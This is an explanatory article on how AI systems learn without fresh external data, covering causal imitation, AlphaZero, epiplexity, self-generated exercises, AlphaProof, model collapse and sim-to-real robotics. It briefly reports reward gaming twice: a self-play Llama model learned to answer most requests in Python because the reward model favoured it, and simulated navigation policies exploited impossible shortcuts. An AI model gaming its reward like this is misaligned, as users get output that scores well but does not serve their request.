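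Offline reinforcement learning has the same weakness. On these records it would favour withholding the drug, which is right in one case and deadly in the other. Its estimates are reliable only if the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, or if somebody assigned the treatment at random. The data alone can't show that the recorded state is that complete.

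In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues quote a strong version of this objection from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation. Pearl argued that a system which only optimises some property of observed data can't get beyond association, whatever that property is. They reply that a learner can passively receive data that somebody else obtained by experiment. For example, a language model trained on a published drug trial report is learning from experimental data. They add that a learner might pick up the method of experimenting from such examples and apply it to something new.

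Researchers tested this on small artificial systems of five variables, A to E, with different causal links in every episode. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed what changed, and used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. An agent learned only by imitating recordings of this expert. D never affected E in the training systems, even indirectly. In the test systems, D was E's strongest influence, so the agent had to discover the link by experimenting. It came close to the best possible score, and its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched rules based on correlations.

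The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a 2022 language model with 70 billion weights, trained only to predict text. It had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of the same two properties. Chinchilla could still identify the correct property when the third was the answer, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

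These experiments used simple systems with few variables and no feedback loops, and the recorded expert knew how to experiment. Lampinen and colleagues also discuss earlier work by Ortega and others, which found that demonstrations alone are not enough in general when a hidden factor influences the expert. If a doctor chooses a treatment after noticing something the records omit, a system that imitates the choice may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

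Pearl's objection therefore still applies to causal facts that nobody has tested, but not to the skill of testing them. A disconnected system could learn from published trials how to design a good trial of a new drug, but it would need results from patients to find out whether the drug works.

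## Can a system generate its own training data?

A system that learns only from recordings is limited to situations that other people or programs have already been in. A system that generates its own data can go further, as long as it can tell which of its attempts were good. In a board game it can use the rules to do this, and a game-playing program gave the clearest early demonstration of learning from self-generated data.

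### Learning chess from the rules

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without studying any human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2018. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network's weights start out random, so its first estimates are useless.

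To choose a move, AlphaZero looks ahead hundreds of times, following moves that the network rates highly and moves that have turned out well so far. The share of this search that goes to each move, π, is usually a better guide than p. When the game ends, the rules give the result z. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

where the sum runs over the legal moves a. There is also a small penalty for large weights. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to lose, the first part comes to (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second part is the penalty from pre-training, with the preferences found by the search in place of the next token. A better network makes the next search better, and the better search produces better targets for the network.

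AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using thousands of specialised processors. It then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, in a 1,000-game match, winning 155 games and losing 6. Once its developers had written the rules and the training program, it could learn without internet access or further human help. But chess is an unusually favourable case because its rules are complete and exact, whereas a physical simulator only approximates the world.

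### Where the information comes from

AlphaZero's success seems to conflict with a basic result in information theory. Let W be something unknown about the world, X the data that somebody has collected about it, and Y anything computed from X. The mutual information I(X;W) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about W. The data processing inequality is

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W).

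For example, if a photograph is too blurred to show whether a number plate ends in 3 or 8, no program can recover the digit from that photograph alone. Sharpening software can produce a crisp 8, but it is no better evidence of the real digit than the blurred photograph.

A related measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's training procedure fit in a short program. If a pseudorandom number generator calculates the program's "random" choices from a short, fixed starting number, every run produces the same trained network. By this measure, the network's megabytes of weights contain hardly more information than the program. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that a measure on which AlphaZero has learned almost nothing must be missing something.

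They trace the problem to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computation. Such an observer could work out the best move in every chess position from the rules alone, and would gain nothing from watching millions of games. A real learner can't do this, so it benefits from patterns that the rules imply but that take a lot of computation to find. The inequality still holds. No matter how many games AlphaZero plays, they contain no information about yesterday's weather, because the rules of chess contain none.

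To measure what a limited learner can gain, Finzi and colleagues consider every program P that can assign a probability to the data X within a time limit T. They pick the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program. The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, a measure of learnable structure. The remaining bits are the data's time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to an observer with that much time.

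A million fair coin tosses have about a million bits of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("heads and tails are equally likely") predicts them as well as any other. A sequence that alternates between heads and tails has little of either. Chess games should have much more epiplexity, since a program that predicts them well has to contain a lot of information about openings and tactics.

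Computation doesn't always produce something to learn. Finzi and colleagues showed this with cellular automata, which are rows of on/off cells that all update together, following a fixed rule based on each cell and its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells would look after 48 updates, using three rules that are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run. Under rule 15 the pattern is simple, and the models learned it almost at once. Under rule 30 they made no progress. Under rule 54 their predictions kept improving slowly throughout training, which is the sign of high epiplexity.

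Nobody can search through all possible programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity from a training run. The simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss:

Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)],

where Zᵢ is the i-th piece of training data, Pᵢ is the model just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the finished model. As an invented example, suppose a model trains on three million tokens, with an average loss of 8 bits per token on the first million, 5 on the second and 4 on the third. If the finished model needs 4 bits per token throughout, the estimate is 4 + 1 + 0 = 5 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes. Coin tosses would give zero because the loss would never fall, and an easy pattern would give little because the loss would fall immediately.

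Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, and the program whose length it estimates might not run within the time limit. They also describe a stricter method, which takes two to ten times as long. The simple estimate is usually several times larger than the stricter one, though the two methods mostly rank datasets in a similar order.

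The theory has gaps as well. The paper proves, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that epiplexity can grow without limit, but the growth it proves is only logarithmic in the data's size, far slower than the growth that appears in natural data. High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the structure in the data is useful for any particular task. The work explains how a system can learn from data it generates, but developers still have to test whether it learns what they want.

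### A language model that sets its own exercises

The rules of chess define both the task and the score, but a language model that trains itself also has to come up with tasks. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model write programming exercises and solve them, and used Python to verify the results.

The model starts as the proposer. It sees a few of its earlier exercises and writes a new program with an input. For example, it might write a program that returns the second-largest number in a list, with the list 4, 9, 7 as the input. Python runs the program and supplies the output, 7. The system discards the exercise if the program crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives different outputs when run twice.

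The same model then acts as the solver, with part of the exercise hidden. In some exercises it gets the program and the input and has to predict the output. In others it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that works. The list 7, 8 would be as correct as the original input here, because Python checks only whether the program returns 7. In the remaining exercises the model gets several inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write a program that also works on examples it wasn't given.

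A correct solution scores 1. The proposer's score depends on the solver's average success rate s over several attempts. It is 1 − s, except that it is 0 when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. With eight attempts, an exercise solved twice gives the proposer 0.75, and one solved seven times gives 0.125. Impossible and trivial exercises score 0 for much the same reason that the K2 Team discarded groups of attempts with identical scores. Training then reinforces both good exercises and good solutions, and the cycle repeats.

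Zhao and colleagues supplied only one exercise, a program that returns its input unchanged. They compared the resulting model with models trained on problems that people had collected. All the models in the table started from versions of Qwen2.5, a language model with 7 billion weights.

| Model | Collected training problems | Coding (%) | Mathematics (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder before this training | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
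| Qwen2.5-Coder after Absolute Zero | None | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

Absolute Zero had the best average, and the model gained 15.2 points in mathematics although it had practised only on programs. However, PRIME-Zero, which used collected problems, scored almost seven points higher in mathematics.

"Zero data" in the paper's subtitle means no task data. Qwen2.5 had already learned to read, program and do some mathematics from an enormous body of human text, and Absolute Zero can't begin without a model that writes working programs. The size of the improvement also depended on the starting model. Versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, while Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, gained only 3.2. Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning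 of this kind adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Either way, the experiment is good evidence that a model without internet access can improve itself at programming, but it tells us little about whether a model can learn from scratch.

### Where self-training stalls

Running Python code can check an answer exactly, but most subjects have no such check. A method called R-Zero uses a vote instead. A model writes questions, answers each one several times and treats its most common answer as correct. If it wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia seven times out of ten, it will train itself to give that answer even more often. Liu and colleagues report that R-Zero improved at first but got worse after three or four rounds, as the accuracy of the answers it trained on fell from 79% to 63%.

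The SPICE paper attributes such declines to two problems. Mistakes accumulate because the model has no outside source to correct them, and the questions become repetitive because the part of the system that writes them has no information that the answering part lacks. SPICE's stored documents are meant to prevent both problems. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 43.9% after training with the documents and 40.7% after training without them.

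The choice of exercises mattered at least as much. SPICE gives the question writer its highest reward when the solver succeeds half the time. A question solved once in eight attempts earns about 0.37 under SPICE's rule and 0.875 under Absolute Zero's. A question solved four times in eight earns 1 under SPICE's rule and 0.5 under Absolute Zero's. When Liu and colleagues kept the documents but used Absolute Zero's rule, the score fell from 44.9% to 40.7%. A loop may therefore stall because of a poor reward, even with plenty of information to draw on.

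A reward model can replace the vote when a question has no single right answer. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used one to score a small Llama model that wrote instructions and then followed them. The model received a higher reward for writing an instruction when its own responses to it scored badly. In some runs the exchange degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the Llama model learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not they called for a program, because such answers scored well.

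Kuba and colleagues stabilised training by having the original model grade each exchange on seven points, such as whether the instruction was clear and the response useful. Both roles received a higher reward for a good grade. The trained model then won 40.6% of comparisons with the original, where a third would mean no improvement. Ordinary reinforcement learning with collected instructions achieved 40.9%. Self-play after that ordinary training raised the figure to 43.1%, although performance fell on a set of typical chatbot requests. They conclude that the quality of the reward model's judgements and human knowledge of the physical world limit the method.

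A fixed judge limits training because a solver can learn to satisfy it completely, after which further practice brings no useful feedback. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tried to raise this limit in *J-Zero* by training the judge as well. To avoid reinforcing the judge's biases by training it on its own scores, they gave it pairs of answers in which one was probably better because of how the system had produced it.

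Some pairs contained the solver's answer and one from the model that wrote the question, which had not been trained to answer. Others contained the solver's direct answer and one it had built by splitting the problem into easier parts. Training minimises −log σ(J⁺ − J⁻), where J⁺ and J⁻ are the judge's scores for the supposedly better and worse answers and σ converts the difference into a probability. If the judge scores the supposedly better answer 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. If it scores that answer 2 points lower, the penalty is 2.13.

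Chu and colleagues report that J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the methods they compared it with got worse after two. It outperformed them by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on tasks without them. A stall after two rounds therefore isn't inevitable, but the loop may not be able to continue forever, because the labels on the pairs are only usually right. Splitting a problem into parts can also produce a worse answer, for instance when the parts depend on each other. Both the language models and the judge had already been trained, so human knowledge and preferences were present from the start.

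### When a proof checker keeps the score

A program can check mathematical proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, and these cover far more than a board game. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, applied AlphaZero's approach to Lean. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary prose into many more formal statements, which AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove. Whenever the checker accepted a proof or disproof, training made AlphaProof more likely to use the steps that led to it.

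An exact checker prevents the failure that ruined R-Zero's training data, because it rejects a faulty proof even when that proof is popular. It also makes some translation mistakes harmless, since a valid proof of a mistranslated problem is still valid training data.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have nine hours for all six. It generated variants of the hardest problems and trained on them during the competition. Language models have since overtaken this result, with Claude Opus 5 producing six correct solutions in 2026, but AlphaProof remains a clear case of a system making reliable training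 data without new facts from outside.

The checker tests only whether a proof is valid for the formal statement. It can't establish that the statement matches what somebody meant, or that the theorem is worth proving. AlphaProof relied on people for both, through its collection of problems and its earlier training on human text and code.

### Pre-training with no natural data

All these language models began with human text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) instead started from random weights and trained their models without text, images or other recorded data.

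Two networks learn together. A generator writes short programs, and a learner tries to predict their output one byte (a number from 0 to 255) at a time. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that could carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Its language has eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts, and every sequence of instructions runs without an error.

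In each round, the system gathers new programs, slightly altered copies of successful ones, and some older programs. It runs them all and trains the learner on the output, as in ordinary pre-training. It then adjusts the generator to write more of the programs that earned a high reward.

Difficulty would be a poor basis for that reward, because the generator could make programs arbitrarily hard to predict by having them print random bytes, from which the learner gains nothing. Cowsik and colleagues considered rewarding difficulty at first, prompted by earlier work such as *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) by Bailey, Wen and colleagues, which applies self-play to formal mathematics.

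The reward they chose depends on the learner's gradient, the list of numbers that shows how changing each weight would affect the loss on a given output. The system compares this gradient with the way the learner's weights have moved since the halfway point of training so far. For program i in round e, the reward is

rᵢ = |⟨∇L(yᵢ; θₑ), Pₑ ⊙ (θ₍ₑ/₂₎ − θₑ)⟩|,

where yᵢ is the program's output, L is the learner's loss, θₑ is its current set of weights, θ₍ₑ/₂₎ is the set from half as many rounds, and Pₑ rescales each weight's movement. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

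Suppose a learner has only two weights, which have moved by 0.2 and 0.1 (the numbers are invented, and the example ignores the rescaling). A program whose gradient is (2, 1) gets a reward of 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. One whose gradient is (1, −2) gets 1 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 = 0, because it pulls the weights in an unrelated direction, as random output tends to do. A program the learner has mastered has a gradient near zero, so it gets almost no reward either. The reward therefore favours output that the learner can't yet predict but that builds on what it has been learning.

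Cowsik and colleagues tested the learner on natural data it had never trained on. The table shows the loss in bits per byte for models with a million weights. Assigning equal probability to all 256 byte values would give a loss of 8 bits per byte.

| Test data | Full method | Random programs, no generator | Rewards shuffled between programs | Reward reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 | 5.96 | 10.62 |
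| Program code in C | 4.16 | 7.92 | 4.79 | 10.60 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 | 3.26 | 11.00 |
| Human DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 | 2.50 | 8.37 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8.02 | 10.57 |

The model improved on everything except random bytes, which are unpredictable. Shuffling the rewards made the results worse, so it matters which program gets which reward. But models trained with shuffled rewards still did far better than those trained on random programs, so the reward accounts for only part of the gain.

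These losses are also high in absolute terms. A large language model trained on text typically has a loss below 1 bit per byte on web text, compared with 5.34 here. The learner had picked up some regularities in text but could not write it.

### What the generator found, and how it scaled

By round 512, the generator had written programs that print the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, and programs that print geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. The researchers drew 164 million programs at random and found none that print any of these four kinds of sequence, which suggests that random search would take more than 53,000 rounds to find one.

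To test whether more computation kept helping, the researchers did larger runs, training models of several sizes on up to 34 billion tokens of self-generated data and combining the predictions of independently trained copies. For each type of natural data, they fitted the curve L(C) = E + A·C^(−α), where C is the amount of computation and E is the loss that remains however much computation is used. For text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much computation multiplies the part of the loss above E by 10^(−0.123), or about 0.75.

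Earlier studies of models trained directly on text found exponents between 0.048 and 0.099, so the self-taught models improved at a comparable or faster rate. Their exponent was also somewhat higher than in earlier work for images, but lower for C code. The exponent describes only how quickly the removable part of the error shrinks. A self-taught model can have the larger exponent and still be much worse, because its E, the part that can't be removed, is higher.

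DNA was an outlier, with an exponent of 0.435 compared with 0.01 to 0.06 in earlier work. Some of the improvement may be trivial, because the DNA file uses only eight of the 256 possible byte values. Learning that alone cuts a model's loss from 8 bits to 3.

The researchers also compared self-play with two fixed sources of artificial data. Models trained on random programs improved much more slowly than those trained by self-play. Models trained on sentences from randomly generated grammars did better than self-play models on text and code, but worse on images, music, audio and speech. Hand-designed data may therefore be the better choice when a developer knows that a system will mostly handle language. Self-play is attractive because nobody has to decide beforehand which kind of structure will matter.

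The learner also showed in-context learning. In one test, it saw pairs of numbers, each followed by their sum, and had to give the sum of the next pair. Sums above 255 wrapped round to start again from zero. At first it guessed common bytes or copied earlier ones. After about four examples it got the last four binary digits of the sum right, and after eight it got the first four right as well. It also learned to reverse strings, look up entries in a list and find the largest of several numbers. The grammar-trained model was good at looking up entries but weak at most of the other tasks.

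Self-play reduced the amount of natural data needed in later training. A model with 24.4 million weights needed 496 million tokens of audio before it stopped improving when it started from random weights, and 320 million when it started from self-play. For images, the figures were 588 million and 421 million. The difference in final quality was small, and the comparison leaves out the computation used for self-play, which Cowsik and colleagues treat as something many later models could share.

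The models were very small, with fewer than 25 million weights, about one fifteen-thousandth as many as the largest K2 model, and their input was limited to 4,096 bytes. The researchers also used some natural data. They didn't train the weights on it, but they used the loss on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. A system that had only self-generated data would need another way to choose them. The results are good evidence that models can learn some of what they normally learn from human data from computation alone, but they don't show how much a large model could learn this way.

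### Facts that computation cannot supply

Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing two things in natural data. Universal structure consists of patterns that occur in many kinds of data, such as copying, recursion and hierarchy. Contingent information consists of facts about a particular world, such as Australia's capital or the closing price of a share. These facts have to come from direct observation or somebody's records.

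The researchers turn this into a formula for a model's loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ.

N is the number of weights, D_c is the amount of contingent information in the training data, and D_u is the amount of universal structure. E is the loss that remains however large these three quantities become. The other letters are constants estimated from experiments, including C, which no longer stands for the amount of computation. Each fraction shrinks as its denominator grows, so increasing any of the three quantities reduces the loss, but none can fully make up for a shortage of the others.

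Self-play increases only D_u. With no natural data, D_c would be zero and the formula would divide by zero, so Cowsik and colleagues treat the whole D_c term as a fixed addition to the loss. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the parts of the loss that self-play can't change add up to 1.5, and the remaining term starts at 1.0 and halves with every tenfold increase in self-play.

| Amount of self-play | Fixed part | Self-play term | Total loss |
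|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |

Another tenfold increase would bring the loss to 1.625, and no further increase would bring it below 1.5. A larger model could lower that limit somewhat, but not the part due to missing facts. The model could still use as many of those facts as someone could fit in its input.

The formula helps organise the question, but the experiment doesn't prove it. It produces the observed curve only if the amount of universal structure grows as a power of the amount of self-play, which the researchers assume. They also cautiously suggest that universal structure may account for much of what ordinary models gain from more data, because the exponents are similar. This remains a hypothesis, since two processes can improve at similar rates for different reasons.

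The distinction also helps explain what other synthetic data can do. A program that generates grammar exercises or logic puzzles adds universal structure. A model that rewrites an encyclopedia article as questions and answers adds no facts, but it can make the existing ones easier to learn. OpenAI and the K2 Team combined synthetic data with large collections of human text, which can supply the facts.

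### Model collapse

Training on self-generated data can also make a model forget. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. The later models did worse on the original text, and some of their output became repetitive or absurd. Rare material tended to disappear before common material.

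Chance alone can cause a model trained on generated text to lose rare words. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly generates a 1,000-word text. The word has a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of never appearing. A second model that learns only from that text and gives no probability to unseen words will never produce it, and neither will any model trained only on the second model's output. Real models give unseen words some probability, but their own errors add to the loss. In the terms used by Cowsik and colleagues, each generation loses contingent information and cannot recover it.

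The outcome depends heavily on whether the original data are kept. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that Shumailov's experiments mostly replaced old data with new, whereas in practice generated text accumulates alongside human text. They analysed the simple case of fitting a straight line to noisy data. If each generation's data replace the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, reaching ten times the original after ten. If all the data are kept, the error after n generations is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times the original. This limit is about 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65. Their experiments with small language models and image models followed the same pattern.

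The reply assumes that the original data is still available and that the total keeps growing. Both assumptions are realistic for a disconnected system with a stored library, but less so for a developer collecting new web pages, who may not be able to tell which ones a model wrote.

Filtering is another remedy. Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained models on generated solutions to a matrix problem and on generated news summaries. Performance fell when they trained on all of the generated data, but selecting the better examples with a verifier prevented the collapse, even when the verifier was imperfect. For example, if a model gets 60% of its answers right, and a verifier accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, then 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.04), or about 93%, of the accepted answers are correct.

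AlphaZero and AlphaProof also trained on their own output, but neither simply copied it. AlphaZero learned from both lost and won games, because the rules supplied the true result of each game and the search usually found better moves than the network alone. AlphaProof reinforced only the steps that led to a proof or disproof the checker accepted. But a filter can only choose among the answers a model generates. If a rare fact has disappeared from all those answers, the system needs the original record to recover it.

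## Do skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world?

AlphaZero could play millions of practice games because simulating a chess game takes very little computation. Robots can practice physical skills in a similar way using a simulator, a program that calculates what would happen if a robot carried out an action. The simulator can run thousands of copies of the robot at once, faster than real time. A simulated robot that falls downstairs causes no damage and can try again immediately, with or without an internet connection.

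A program can simulate chess exactly because the rules are complete, but a robot simulator only approximates the real world. Someone has to measure the weight of each part, the strength of the motors and the friction between a fingertip and a cup, and enter the results into the program. These measurements are what Cowsik and colleagues call contingent information. More simulated practice doesn't make them more accurate, and any error in them is repeated in every attempt.

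### Where simulators go wrong

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish between how much a simulator differs from the real environment and how much this matters to a particular policy. They measure the second as

G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|,

where J is the average total reward that policy π earns in each environment. If a robot succeeds in 90% of simulated attempts and 60% of real ones, G is 30 percentage points. This loss of performance is the sim-to-real gap.

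Touch is one of the hardest things to simulate. Real materials bend under pressure, and their surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping, but most simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid to save computation. Real motors respond with a delay and weaken as the battery drains, and joints wear out. Turbulent air is chaotic, so tiny differences in starting conditions soon produce a different gust. Simulated people usually move in simple, fixed patterns. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) notes that errors in a robot's shape or joint limits are easier to correct than errors in friction, contact or delay.

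Training can make these errors more harmful because it reinforces whatever scores well in the simulator. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) mentions policies that learned to take shortcuts through spaces a real robot couldn't cross. Similarly, the hospital robot that learned from recordings preferred doors whose value it had overestimated. The same paper cites evidence that cruder simulations can prepare robots better for real navigation than more detailed ones. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that a simulator can't copy the world exactly and doesn't need to, as long as the policy can tolerate the differences.

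### Measuring, correcting and varying the simulator

The most direct remedy is to measure the real system. Engineers send the same commands to the robot and to its simulated copy, compare the movements, and adjust the simulator's masses, friction and delays until the movements match. This works poorly when the simulator has no setting for the cause of the error. For example, no choice of mass or friction will make a rigid simulated arm bend like a soft one. In that case, engineers can use real recordings to fit a correction and add it to the simulator's predictions.

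Domain randomization takes a different approach by training the policy in many simulated worlds with different settings. As Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, put it, the real world may then look to the model like just another variation. They trained a network on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. For a policy π and n simulated worlds, training maximises the average reward

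(1/n) Σ Jᵢ(π),

where Jᵢ(π) is the average total reward in world i.

Suppose a two-fingered gripper has to lift a cup that weighs 3 newtons (about 300 grams). To keep the cup from slipping, each finger must press with at least 1.5/μ newtons, where μ is the friction coefficient. The gripper gets a reward of 1 for holding the cup and loses 0.05 for each newton of force, since squeezing too hard could break it. The engineers think μ is 0.5 but randomize it over 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

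| Pressure per finger (newtons) | Worlds in which the cup holds | Reward when μ = 0.5 | Average reward over the five worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 of 5 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 3.75 | 4 of 5 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A policy trained only at a friction of 0.5 learns to press with 3 newtons and drops a wet cup whose friction is 0.3. The randomized policy learns to press with 5 newtons and holds the wet cup, but it squeezes dry cups harder than necessary. It would still drop an oily cup with a friction of 0.2, which is outside the training range and needs 7.5 newtons. Widening the range doesn't always help. Holding a cup with a friction of 0.05 would take 30 newtons and reduce the reward by 1.5, so a policy that maximises the average reward would let that cup fall. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that developers usually calibrate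 the simulator first to make the randomized worlds cover the real one, so even randomization starts with measurements.

### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

In 2019, OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). An ordinary program calculated which turns would solve the puzzle, so the hand only had to learn how to carry them out. Over several months, the hand's policy trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

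The researchers used a program to choose the randomization ranges. Training began in one simulated world based on measurements of the real hand. The program repeatedly set one property, such as the cube's size, to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. It widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (about 9.8 on Earth) and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.

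They compared this method with hand-picked ranges on an easier task, turning a plain block to one requested position after another. The score was the number of positions reached in a row, up to 50.

| Training | Average in simulation | Average on the real hand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked ranges, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 | 39.8 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 | 27.2 |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 14.7 |

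The two 14-day policies scored almost the same in simulation, but on the real hand one did about five times as well as the other. Each real-world average comes from only ten trials, though a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. A skill can also depend closely on particular hardware. An older policy averaged 18.8 in the team's earlier work but only 4.0 when they ran it again, presumably because they had since modified the hand and its simulator.

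The best policy completed a full scramble of the Rubik's cube, which is as hard as solving it, in two of ten trials and got at least halfway in six. The cube in these trials contained sensors that reported the angle of each face. When the system had to work out the angles from camera images, it got halfway in two trials and never finished.

The policy was never trained on the real hand, and the vision network was never trained on real photographs. The real-world data in training were measurements. The researchers recorded the real hand's joint positions during a series of commands and adjusted the simulated hand to match. They matched the simulated cube to a real one only roughly. The vision network needed randomization to work on real images. Without it, the network's average error in judging the cube's orientation was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With it,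 the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

The policy also had a short-term memory, which it used to adapt to the particular cube it was handling. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds, but after many flips each one took about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the memory partway through, the policy slowed down again. This resembles in-context learning, because the policy adjusted to its surroundings without any change to its weights.

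### Fifty seconds of flight

Swift, a racing drone developed at the University of Zurich and Intel, relied on fitted corrections to its simulator instead of randomized physics. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023), it raced three human champions on a 75-metre course with seven gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races, including most of its races against each champion, and its best race time was half a second faster than the best human time.

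The policy first practised for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. The researchers then recorded three flights of the real drone on the course, about 50 seconds in total, while external cameras tracked its exact position. They used these flights to model the errors in the drone's estimates of its own position and in the simulator's physics. To correct the physics at a given moment, the program finds the five most similar moments in the recordings and averages the differences between real and simulated acceleration. If the simulator predicts an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, and the real acceleration in those five moments was on average 1 lower than the simulated one, the corrected value is 19. The policy then practised for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator.

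Swift needed more real data than those 50 seconds. The researchers used flight recordings from the course to fit the simulator's equations for air resistance, and logs from the drone to fit the simulator's models of the battery and motors. Collecting such data takes a drone, a course and measuring equipment, but no internet connection.

In simulated tests with realistic errors, Swift's policy could complete a lap, while a policy trained with domain randomization couldn't. Swift had an advantage because its policy had trained with real data. Other methods got further around the course when the researchers gave them the same model of position errors, but only Swift finished reliably. However, Swift had not learned to recover from a crash, and a change in lighting could make it fail because the gates would no longer look as they had in training.

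### What robots could do by 2026

Researchers could move a later racing policy to a different drone without retraining it. In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) trained the policy in simulation to turn camera images into flight commands. On a real drone, it flew at up to 21 metres per second (76 kilometres per hour), performed an inverted loop and adjusted its route as the battery ran down.

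According to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026), a humanoid robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds in Beijing in August 2026, almost a second faster than the human record. This is weak evidence about simulation, because one robotics specialist attributed the Beijing records mostly to mechanical improvements. Stopping is a clearer case of the sim-to-real gap. TechRadar's *Humanoid robots are breaking our world records at the Robot Games* (2026) reports that researchers have made sprinting robots stop safely in simulation but not yet in reality. Associated Press' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reports that Tiangong Ultra crashed into a padded barrier and fell after an 8.86-second run in an earlier round.

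Household work remains difficult even inside a simulator. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test in which nine language models wrote programs to control a simulated humanoid. All nine steered it through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in a rack in 90 attempts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts across all ten tasks. Grasping failures are hard to interpret because simulators model contact least accurately. A real hand might hold a dish that a simulated one drops, or the reverse.

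The same article describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra or a later version used real robot arms to try to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original control software, and in all ten after engineers improved that software without changing the model. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a robot's poor performance may come from its controls as well as from what its model has learned.

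### Simulators learned from recordings

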